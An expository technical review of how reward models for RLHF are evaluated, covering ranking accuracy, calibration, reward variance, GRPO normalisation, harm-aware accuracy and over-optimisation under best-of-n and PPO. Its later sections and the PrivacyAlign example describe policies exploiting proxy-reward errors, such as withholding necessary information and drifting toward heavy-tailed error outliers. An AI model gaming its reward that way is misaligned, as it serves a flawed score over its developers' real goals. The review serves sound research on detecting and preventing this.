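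Calibration error measures how far the reward model's confidence is from its accuracy. Wen and colleagues group pairs with similar score gaps, use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each group's gap into a probability that the model's ordering is correct, and compare that probability with the share of pairs the model orders correctly. For a one-point gap, the formula gives a probability of about 73%, so the group adds no error if the model orders that share of its pairs correctly.

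A reward model can therefore have a low calibration error and be worthless. If it gives all answers nearly the same score and orders half the pairs correctly, it is almost perfectly calibrated. A perfect proxy can also have a large calibration error. In this experiment the true reward determines which answer is better, with no noise, so a proxy identical to it would have zero absolute error and order every pair correctly. But for pairs with a one-point lead, the formula would predict only a 73% chance of correct ordering, giving the proxy a calibration error of 27 percentage points on those pairs.

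The experiment does not settle whether ranking or accurate scoring matters more, because the table does not include absolute error. The closest measure is Pearson correlation, which is highest when the proxy reward is a positive linear transformation of the true reward. That is the condition for ordering all policies correctly by their average reward on a prompt. Even so, Pearson correlation did not beat Kendall's tau for PPO, perhaps because of how Wen and colleagues made their proxies. They reversed labels at random, which probably damages both the order and the spacing of the scores, so the experiment may have included few proxies with the right order but badly wrong spacing.

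### Human votes on nine policies

Wen and colleagues used a reward model to judge which policy was better in their main experiments. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different popular reward model that did well on RewardBench. They then put these nine policies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

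Frick and colleagues used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a policy on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and the other came from a randomly chosen place in that reward model's ranking. DPO then trained on these pairs without sampling new answers from the policy.

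Only the order of the reward model's scores can affect such a policy, because the training pairs depend on nothing else. The experiment can therefore show which test of ranking works best, but not whether accurate scores help.

The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine policies scored lower. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

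Frick and colleagues then tested how well 12 measures in 12 subject areas predicted these scores. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the policies' results. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on tasks such as maths and coding was a somewhat weaker predictor. After they adjusted for the style of the answers, the correlations fell slightly for human preference but not for correctness.

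Reward models with a serious weakness in one area tended to produce worse policies than their average accuracy would suggest. When Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy, the correlation with policy quality reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training.

Kendall's tau had almost no correlation with the results in Frick and colleagues' study. This does not necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues, because the two studies used tau to compare different rankings. Wen and colleagues compared rankings of answers to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues used each reward model's judgements to rank 20 language models, and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Training uses the reward model's judgements of individual answers, including the wrong ones, but a reward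 model that misjudges many answers can still rank the 20 models well because its errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons.

With only nine reward models, the estimate is imprecise. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results also tends to overstate how well that measure predicts them. The nine models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' results, but all nine had been chosen partly for doing well on RewardBench. The negative correlation is therefore evidence that RewardBench could no longer separate the leading reward models in 2024, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark could still separate good models from bad ones.

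### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

*RewardBench 2*, published at ICLR 2026, replaces the old benchmark with harder questions, mostly based on previously unreleased prompts from real users. For most questions, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The final score averages results in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths, safety and following precise instructions.

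The study tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 on seven sets of tasks, including maths and coding. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 language model that had not yet been through preference training. The researchers chose it because stronger models answered too many of the questions correctly in most of their 16 attempts, leaving the reward models little to choose between. The correlation might therefore be lower for a stronger model.

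The results were different when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The table shows some of these results. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their figures are comparable only within a column. The policy's average before training was 54.1.

| Starting model and data for the reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
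|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data only, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

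The reward model in the first row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and the best result in best-of-16, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Two other reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also had high benchmark scores, but they produced policies that averaged only 55.8 and 56.4. *RewardBench 2* concludes that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage, meaning that one descends from the other or from a close relative. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, so the weak PPO results came only from differences in their later training.

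Unfamiliar prompts seem to cause a similar but smaller loss. The third row's reward model shared the policy's lineage, but its training data did not include the Tulu prompts used for PPO.

Benchmark accuracy made little difference among nine reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Accuracy did matter when benchmark scores were lower. Three reward models with reversed labels scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

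It is unclear why lineage matters so much. The Llama-based reward models did very well at choosing among the Tulu model's answers in best-of-16, so the reason cannot be that they are unable to judge its ordinary answers. They may be worse at judging the unusual answers that the policy produces as PPO changes it. Or they may give the policy's outputs scores that are too close together, which Razin and colleagues found can slow training even when the ranking is perfect.

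The narrow range among the nine matched reward models may be partly due to how the researchers reported the results. They tried several settings for each reward model and kept the best policy from any point in training. This hides any later decline, so a reward model that would eventually have ruined the policy can look as good as one that would not have.

They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

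### Different tests, different winners

Which reward model ranks better can also depend on the test. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared a conventional reward model with a generative one, which writes an assessment of the answer before scoring it. Both types started from Qwen3 models and used the same training data. The conventional type scored higher on the original RewardBench, by 86.3 to 84.3 at 8 billion parameters and by 89.9 to 87.2 at 14 billion. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers and the difficulty of the comparison, the generative type scored higher, by 78.7 to 70.3 at the smaller size and by 80.3 to 70.9 at the larger.

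Best-of-8 results agreed with RM-Bench. The generative type did better in 18 of 20 comparisons across two answering models, two sizes and five measures, though often by less than a point.

Jian and colleagues also trained policies with the smaller generative reward model and with Skywork, a conventional reward model that scores 92.5 on RewardBench and 70.1 on RM-Bench. The generative reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's average on an instruction-following test from 40.1 to 49.2, while Skywork raised it to 46.7. A stronger 14-billion-parameter policy started at 89.0 and reached 90.9 with the generative reward model and 89.8 with Skywork.

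A developer who chose by RewardBench score would have picked the worse reward model here. But the researchers were testing their own method against few alternatives, and they note that exposure to the test data may have inflated Skywork's RewardBench score. Skywork is also based on Llama, while the policies and the generative reward model are based on Qwen, so the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2* could explain part of the gap.

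In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) show how a policy can suffer from a fault that ordinary test pairs rarely expose. They trained small AI agents to complete tasks such as writing messages without revealing private information. Untrained models agreed with the human verdict 43% to 52% of the time, and using them as reward models made the policies worse. After training, the reward models agreed 77% to 83% of the time, and using them raised by 5 to 7 percentage points the share of answers that neither leaked private details nor left out necessary ones.

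However, the policies achieved this partly by leaving out necessary information, which they did in 59% to 62% of their answers, up from 41% to 53% before training. Tamber and colleagues had not trained the reward models to detect omissions, because annotators had marked too few in the dataset. With so few omissions, a reward model could do well on its test pairs without being good at spotting them, but omissions became common once a policy learned to withhold information. A judge that could read human comments on two other answers to the same prompt produced better policies, with gains of 8 to 15 points.

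### Why the correlations differ

In all the larger comparisons, reward models that rank very badly produce bad policies. *RewardBench 2* and Wen and colleagues both find that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO. But the size of the correlation varies widely, and the figures come from very different experiments.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Judge of the policies | Correlation with accuracy |
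|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO, no penalty | Another reward model | 0.61 (0.48 in a repeat) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven sets of tasks | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 17 | PPO with penalty | Nine sets of tasks | 0.72 (0.21 without the worst reward model) |

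The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy depends heavily on which reward models are compared. Across the 17 reward models with published scores in *RewardBench 2*, the Pearson correlation is 0.72 when the policy is trained with PPO. Without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, it falls to 0.21, and among the nine that matched the policy's lineage and prompts it is about −0.26. The correlation for best-of-16 is much less sensitive to the selection, at 0.92 for all 17 reward models, 0.87 without the worst one, and 0.72 among the matched nine. A high correlation over a wide range of reward models may therefore offer little help to a developer choosing among several good ones for PPO.

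The methods also differ in how they use the reward model. Best-of-n and Frick and colleagues' version of DPO apply it to answers from an unchanged language model. PPO keeps changing the policy, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those in the test. In PPO, the size of the scores also matters, as well as their order.

Differences in lineage lowered the correlation for PPO in *RewardBench 2* but could not have done so in Wen and colleagues' main experiment, where every reward model and policy began as the same Llama model. The correlation in *RewardBench 2* is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, and about 0.9 without the five that had a different lineage or unfamiliar prompts. Nearly all of the higher correlation comes from the three reward models with reversed labels, since the other nine produced almost equally good policies.

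## Why can a reward model with a perfect ranking still teach badly?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly, because policy gradient depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the answers the policy is likely to produce all have nearly the same score, training changes the policy very slowly.

### How small gaps slow training

In the simplest setting, each output has an adjustable number called a logit, and the output's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The push that policy gradient gives an output is the rate at which its logit changes, which equals the output's probability times its reward's distance from the average.

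In the earlier example, three equally likely outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. Training on the true reward lowers the worst output's logit and raises the best output's, so the gap between them grows at a rate of 0.333. A reward model that scores the same outputs 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them perfectly, but no score is more than 0.01 from the average, so the gap grows at only 0.0067, a fiftieth of the rate. Stretching the scores over a wider range may not be possible, because the reward model may use the rest of its range for outputs that the policy almost never produces.

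Reward variance measures how widely the scores of likely outputs spread:

reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)², over outputs sampled from the policy

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs. In the example, it is 0.169 for the true reward and 0.00007 for the reward model.

In this setting, without a penalty, reward variance limits the speed of training because the average reward can never rise faster than the current variance. The average reward rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared logit changes. For an output with probability p, the squared change is p² × (reward − average)², which is never more than p × (reward − average)². Summed over all outputs, these upper bounds equal the reward variance.

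### Three theorems

A low reward variance would do little harm if it grew quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient cannot recover quickly, because the higher derivatives of the training objective also shrink when the variance is low. For any language model that turns logits into probabilities in the usual way, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

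C / (average reward variance at the start)^(1/3)

C depends on the size of the gain, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of an output and how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. If C stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to gains in both the true reward and the proxy reward, with or without a penalty.

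This is only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. However, *MMR1* (2025) shows that for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

The second theorem compares a reward model that ranks perfectly with one that ranks almost everything wrongly. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible outputs. The inaccurate reward model gives one good output a much higher score than all the others and ranks the others in reverse, so it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with it still reaches the desired true reward in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by the good output's starting probability. Training with the perfectly ranking model can take arbitrarily long, because its scores for likely outputs can be arbitrarily close together. Razin and colleagues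 extend this result to almost any two levels of accuracy, so at nearly every level some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training.

The third theorem shows that which reward model is better depends on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two good outputs. One reward model gives a high score to the first output and the same low score to everything else, and a second reward model does the same for the second output. A policy that already produces the first output fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model. The second reward model gives nearly all of this policy's outputs the same score, so training with it can take arbitrarily long. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces the second output, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

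The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, and the second and third theorems also assume that each output has its own logit. In practice, language models share parameters between outputs, and training uses gradients estimated from samples.

### The Pythia experiment

To test these results, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied the share of prompts whose pairs were on-policy, meaning that the starting policy generated the answers. The answers in the other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

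They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This leaves the ranking of answers to each prompt perfect, but the policy gets almost no signal from half of its training prompts. Because rewards are scaled down on only half of the prompts, the reward model can also give a higher average score over all prompts to the policy with the lower average true reward.

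| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, artificial | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. After one epoch, which here was half a pass through the prompts, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

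Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation for accuracy depends on the artificial reward model, which ranks perfectly. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the other five models identically, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Only one order of the six models by true gain after the first epoch fits the published rank correlations. The model with 50% on-policy pairs came first, and the artificial model came fifth, ahead of the one with no on-policy pairs. In that order, variance and on-policy accuracy each have a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with true gain among the other five models.

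Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with a smaller Pythia model, and the advantage of variance over accuracy mostly disappeared.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different fine-tuning before the experiment | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
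| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

All five rows include an artificial perfect ranker, so including one does not always make the correlation for accuracy negative. The combined measure had the highest correlation in every row, although that correlation was weak in the third, where the ordinary reward models had very similar variances. All these correlations are imprecise because each experiment had only six reward models.

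The variances are comparable only because Razin and colleagues scaled each reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. Otherwise, doubling every score would quadruple the variance without adding any information. In their preliminary tests, multiplying a reward model's scores by a larger number did not change the trends. They point out that this also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

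### Slower with the true reward

In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the policy's true reward more than training on the true reward itself did. This result is as much evidence against judging a proxy by absolute error as against judging it by ranking. The true reward has no error, ranks perfectly and spaces every answer correctly, so any measure of closeness to the true reward would rate it best.

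The normalisation may explain this. Each reward model's scores have a total variance of 1, and the reward variance is the part that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the true reward this part is only 0.256, so about three quarters of the total variance comes from differences in average score between prompts. A policy can change only its answers, so it can't use the differences between prompts. The ordinary reward models had more of their variance within prompts, perhaps because they learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

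The proxies' advantage was temporary. With longer training, their true reward levelled off sooner, and it can eventually fall. The accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy. A developer might therefore prefer one reward model for a short run and another for a long run.

High variance doesn't help if the wrong answers get the high scores. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three of the 1-billion-parameter starting policies, and training with it raised the proxy reward the most. But it was the least accurate of the four, and the gain in true reward was the smallest for two of the policies and the second smallest for the third. Each of the other three reward models worked best for one of the policies, in line with the third theorem.

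### What GRPO's normalisation changes

Policy gradient methods differ in how they estimate the policy's average reward. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) explains that PPO trains a separate model to predict it, while RLOO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) estimate it from several answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the average only reduces noise and leaves the exact gradient unchanged. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

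adjusted reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO's normalization removes any constant added to all of a prompt's scores and any positive multiple applied to them. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the tiny gaps no longer slow training. On each prompt, the artificial reward model's scores are a multiple of the true reward, so GRPO would turn both into the same adjusted rewards, and the artificial model would no longer teach more slowly. Razin and colleagues did not test this, because they used GRPO only with the public reward models.

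Uneven spacing remains a problem, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which rewards are above the average. Training on the proxy rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 still pushes the middle answer's probability down, while training on the true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 pushes it up. The spacing stops mattering only when a group has two answers, because GRPO then gives the higher-scoring one 1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between them.

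Dividing by a very small standard deviation can also turn meaningless differences into strong training signals. If a reward model's scores for three equally good answers differ by 0.001 through noise, GRPO treats those differences as large. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) warns that the adjusted rewards become unstable as the standard deviation approaches zero. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO was unstable and often failed to converge with a reward model that scored each answer separately, but ran steadily with one that scored all the answers together. The joint model was also more accurate on average, so the comparison doesn't show whether normalisation caused the instability.

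If all the answers in a group have the same score, GRPO has no differences to scale up. This is common with pass-or-fail rewards. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time will produce at least one success in a group of eight answers only about 8% of the time, and it learns nothing from the other groups. *SEVA* (2026) addresses this by adding up rewards for several parts of a task, such as the format and the final label, so the total can vary within a group even when the final label is always wrong.

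GRPO also changed the results with the public reward models. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, RLOO gave a true gain of 0.320 with the best reward model and 0.274 to 0.280 with the other three. With GRPO, all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, and the reward model that had been best under RLOO gave the smallest gain by a narrow margin.

### Errors that help

Shang and colleagues study how individual errors in a proxy reward affect training. They analyse policy gradient on a single prompt and sort the errors by their effect on the true reward.

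| Error in the proxy reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best output | Harmful: training can lead the policy to the bad output |
| A bad but likely output scores above the policy's average, though below the best output | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on the bad output |
| An output has a wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Usually benign: the output does not gain probability |
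| An output that the policy almost never produces has a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre but likely output scores too low | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

The benign cases have exceptions. If the best output scores below average, training will lower its probability. An output with a low score can also gain probability if the model represents it similarly to outputs with high scores. For rare outputs, the guarantee requires the starting probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts, so it offers little reassurance about long runs.

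The beneficial case is the most surprising. Suppose a prompt has five possible outputs. Their true rewards, taken from a simulation by Shang and colleagues, are 1 for the best, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for each of three bad ones. At the start, the policy is much more likely to produce the mediocre output than any other. The proxy matches the true reward except that it gives the mediocre output −1.

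| | Best output | Mediocre output | Each bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 59% | 13.3% |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Logit change under the true reward | +0.009 | +0.424 | −0.144 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Logit change under the proxy | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.003 |

Under the true reward, the average starts at 0.08, so both the best and the mediocre output are above it. But the mediocre output is 59 times as likely and its logit rises about 46 times as fast, so the best output loses probability even though its logit is also rising. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the average approaches 0.8 and the reward variance falls towards zero. The best output is still 0.2 above the average, but it is so rare that its logit hardly moves. Under the proxy, only the best output is above the average, so the policy moves towards it from the start.

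The proxy is worse than the true reward on both usual tests. Its absolute error is 0.36, and it ties three pairs of outputs that it should separate. Starting reward variance also favors the true reward, at 0.78 compared with 0.04 for the proxy. Shang and colleagues note that starting variance cannot explain the proxy's advantage, because the collapse under the true reward comes later.

The extra time needed under the true reward can provably be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. But the guaranteed minimum ratio between the two times grows slowly. Making the best output 1,000 times rarer raises that minimum by a factor of only about 1.7, although the actual ratio may be much larger.

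The error helps only if training lasts long enough and the developer wants more than a mediocre result. In the example, training on the true reward quickly raises the average true reward at first, while training on the proxy slightly lowers it because the policy is moving away from an output worth 0.8. A developer who stopped early would do better training on the true reward.

Shang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the answer followed, and the other gave one point only if the answer followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, half points could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both in about half of the runs and neither in the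 rest. For another pair of instructions, only half points worked.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers seldom know the true rewards, so they can't sort every error in this way. But they can tell whether an answer's proxy score is below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues use this comparison in harm-aware accuracy, which ignores some ranking errors that are unlikely to do harm.

Each test example has one preferred answer and one or more rejected answers. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as right if the preferred answer scores higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as right if

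highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

Shang and colleagues estimate the policy's average score for each prompt from ten sampled answers. Suppose the average is 5, the preferred answer scores 3 and a rejected answer scores 4. The order is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't count this as an error because training would push both answers down. If the answers scored 5.5 and 6 instead, the example would count as wrong under both measures, because training would push the rejected answer up.

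They tested the measure by training four language models with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each and ArmoRM as the true reward. The table gives the Spearman correlation, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the gain in true reward. The last two columns show how much of the largest possible gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest score on each measure.

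| Starting model | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Gain lost, ordinary accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly improves the predictions for the two Llama models. It picks the best reward model for each, but both picks are the same reward model, so they are weaker evidence than two separate successes. For OLMo, it picks that reward model again, although it is one of the worst there. For Qwen, harm-aware and ordinary accuracy are nearly identical because very few misranked answers score below the policy's average.

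Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to examples whose answers the policy was likely to produce, but this did not help consistently. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts made the predictions much worse. The researchers suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any ranking-based measure to predict training well.

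Neither accuracy measure predicted how differently one of the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, would affect two policies. It produced the largest gain in true reward of the 13 for OLMo, 0.281, but with the smaller Llama model, true reward fell by 1.945. When a GPT model compared answers from the trained and original Llama models, it preferred the trained model's only 0.9% of the time. Ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in both cases because it does not depend on the policy. Harm-aware accuracy does depend on the policy, but it was still nearly the same, at 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama.

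## Does a good ranking survive strong optimisation?

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still give bad results under strong optimisation. Optimisation favours the answers with the highest proxy scores, and ordinary test pairs include very few of those. If the proxy's errors are mild and unrelated to quality, more optimisation keeps raising the true score. But if the worst errors lie near the top of the ranking, the true score can stall or fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

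Best-of-64 returns an answer from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking nearly half the time. In a test on randomly drawn pairs, only 2% of the pairs include such an answer, and one pair in 10,000 has two. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this a blind spot in the evaluation of reward models, because a fault in the top 1% can determine the result of best-of-n but barely change an average.

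### When the noise is normal

In the simplest model of an imperfect proxy,

proxy score = true score + noise

where the true scores and the noise are independent and both normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy score and true score. If we draw two candidates at random, the difference between their proxy scores and the difference between their true scores also have correlation ρ. The proxy orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, which gives

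pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If a candidate's proxy score is x above average, its expected true score is only ρ²x above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and explain that selection on the proxy favours both quality and lucky noise, in proportion to their variances.

The table applies the model to best-of-16. Gains are in standard deviations of the true score.

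| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true score | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 5.71 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 90% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |

At 75% accuracy, a developer who trusted the scores would expect a gain of 2.50 and get 1.25. This shortfall is entirely an error in the scores, because multiplying each score's distance from the average by ρ² would correct the forecast without changing the ranking. Perfect selection would give a gain of 1.77, which is 0.52 more than the developer gets. That loss comes from errors in the ranking, so rescaling the scores can't recover it.

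For any n, the true gain is ρ times the gain from perfect selection. It therefore keeps growing as n grows, and of two such proxies, the one with the higher pairwise accuracy is always better. If all proxies behaved this way, a developer using best-of-n would only need to know their pairwise accuracy.

### A proxy that ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly

Now suppose a proxy gives the exact true score to 999 answers in every 1,000 and adds a huge bonus of random size, unrelated to quality, to the remaining one. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include an answer with a bonus, and the proxy ranks about half of those correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.9%. The table compares this proxy's true gain in best-of-n with the gain from the 75% proxy above.

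| Answers drawn | True gain, 99.9% accuracy with rare bonuses | True gain, 75% accuracy with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 2.72 |

With more than about 350 answers, the proxy that ranks three-quarters of pairs correctly does better than the one that ranks nearly all pairs correctly. With 10,000 answers, at least one almost certainly has a bonus, and the second proxy does no better than a random choice.

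The fault is nearly harmless when n is small. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in the top share δ of their rankings, their average true rewards in best-of-n differ by at most

(highest true reward − lowest true reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

For δ = 0.001, this is 1.6% of the range at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000. A developer who sees steady improvement up to n = 100 therefore can't conclude that it will continue to n = 1,000.

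They also prove that best-of-n performance can decline as more answers are drawn only if the average true reward falls somewhere as we move up the proxy's ranking. If it rises all the way to the top, drawing more answers never lowers performance. This qualifies an earlier result by Khalaf and colleagues. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises that result as showing that, for a broad class of such methods, performance inevitably improves at first and then declines.

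### Errors that make an extreme score meaningless

An answer can get a very high proxy score because it is very good or because the proxy's error is very large. Whether the score is evidence of quality depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a score could have come from a mediocre answer with an error of 10 or from an answer one point better with an error of 9. The table shows how many times more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10 under three distributions. It also shows what Gui and colleagues prove about best-of-n when true rewards are bounded and the errors are independent of them.

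| Distribution of errors | 2 compared with 3 | 9 compared with 10 | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 times | 13,000 times | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Levels off below the maximum |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.9 times | 1.5 times | Eventually returns to the average |

With normal errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality, but with Student's t errors, a higher score eventually stops being evidence of quality. Student's t is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the true reward fell before n reached 512 for each of the four heaviest-tailed distributions, at all six levels of correlation they tried. A higher correlation shifted and softened the decline but did not prevent it.

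In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for a developer who accepts any answer whose proxy score is above a threshold. They assume that the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with much heavier tails than the true reward, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to where it started as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

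Kwa and colleagues also prove that the usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a policy that produces answers with errors above 100 10% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 15, at a divergence of 1.06. Producing errors above 10,000 0.1% of the time gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.02, and producing errors above a million 0.001% of the time gives it at 0.0003. The penalty shrinks towards zero, and the true reward does not improve. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a gain of 15 would need a divergence of at least 112. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", but note that other kinds of policy also score highly and that training may find those instead.

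Reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, and found that the scores one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to text from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for sequences with extreme scores, using a method from work on jailbreaks. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and the chat model was very unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, but would require a divergence of 13 from the chat model. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

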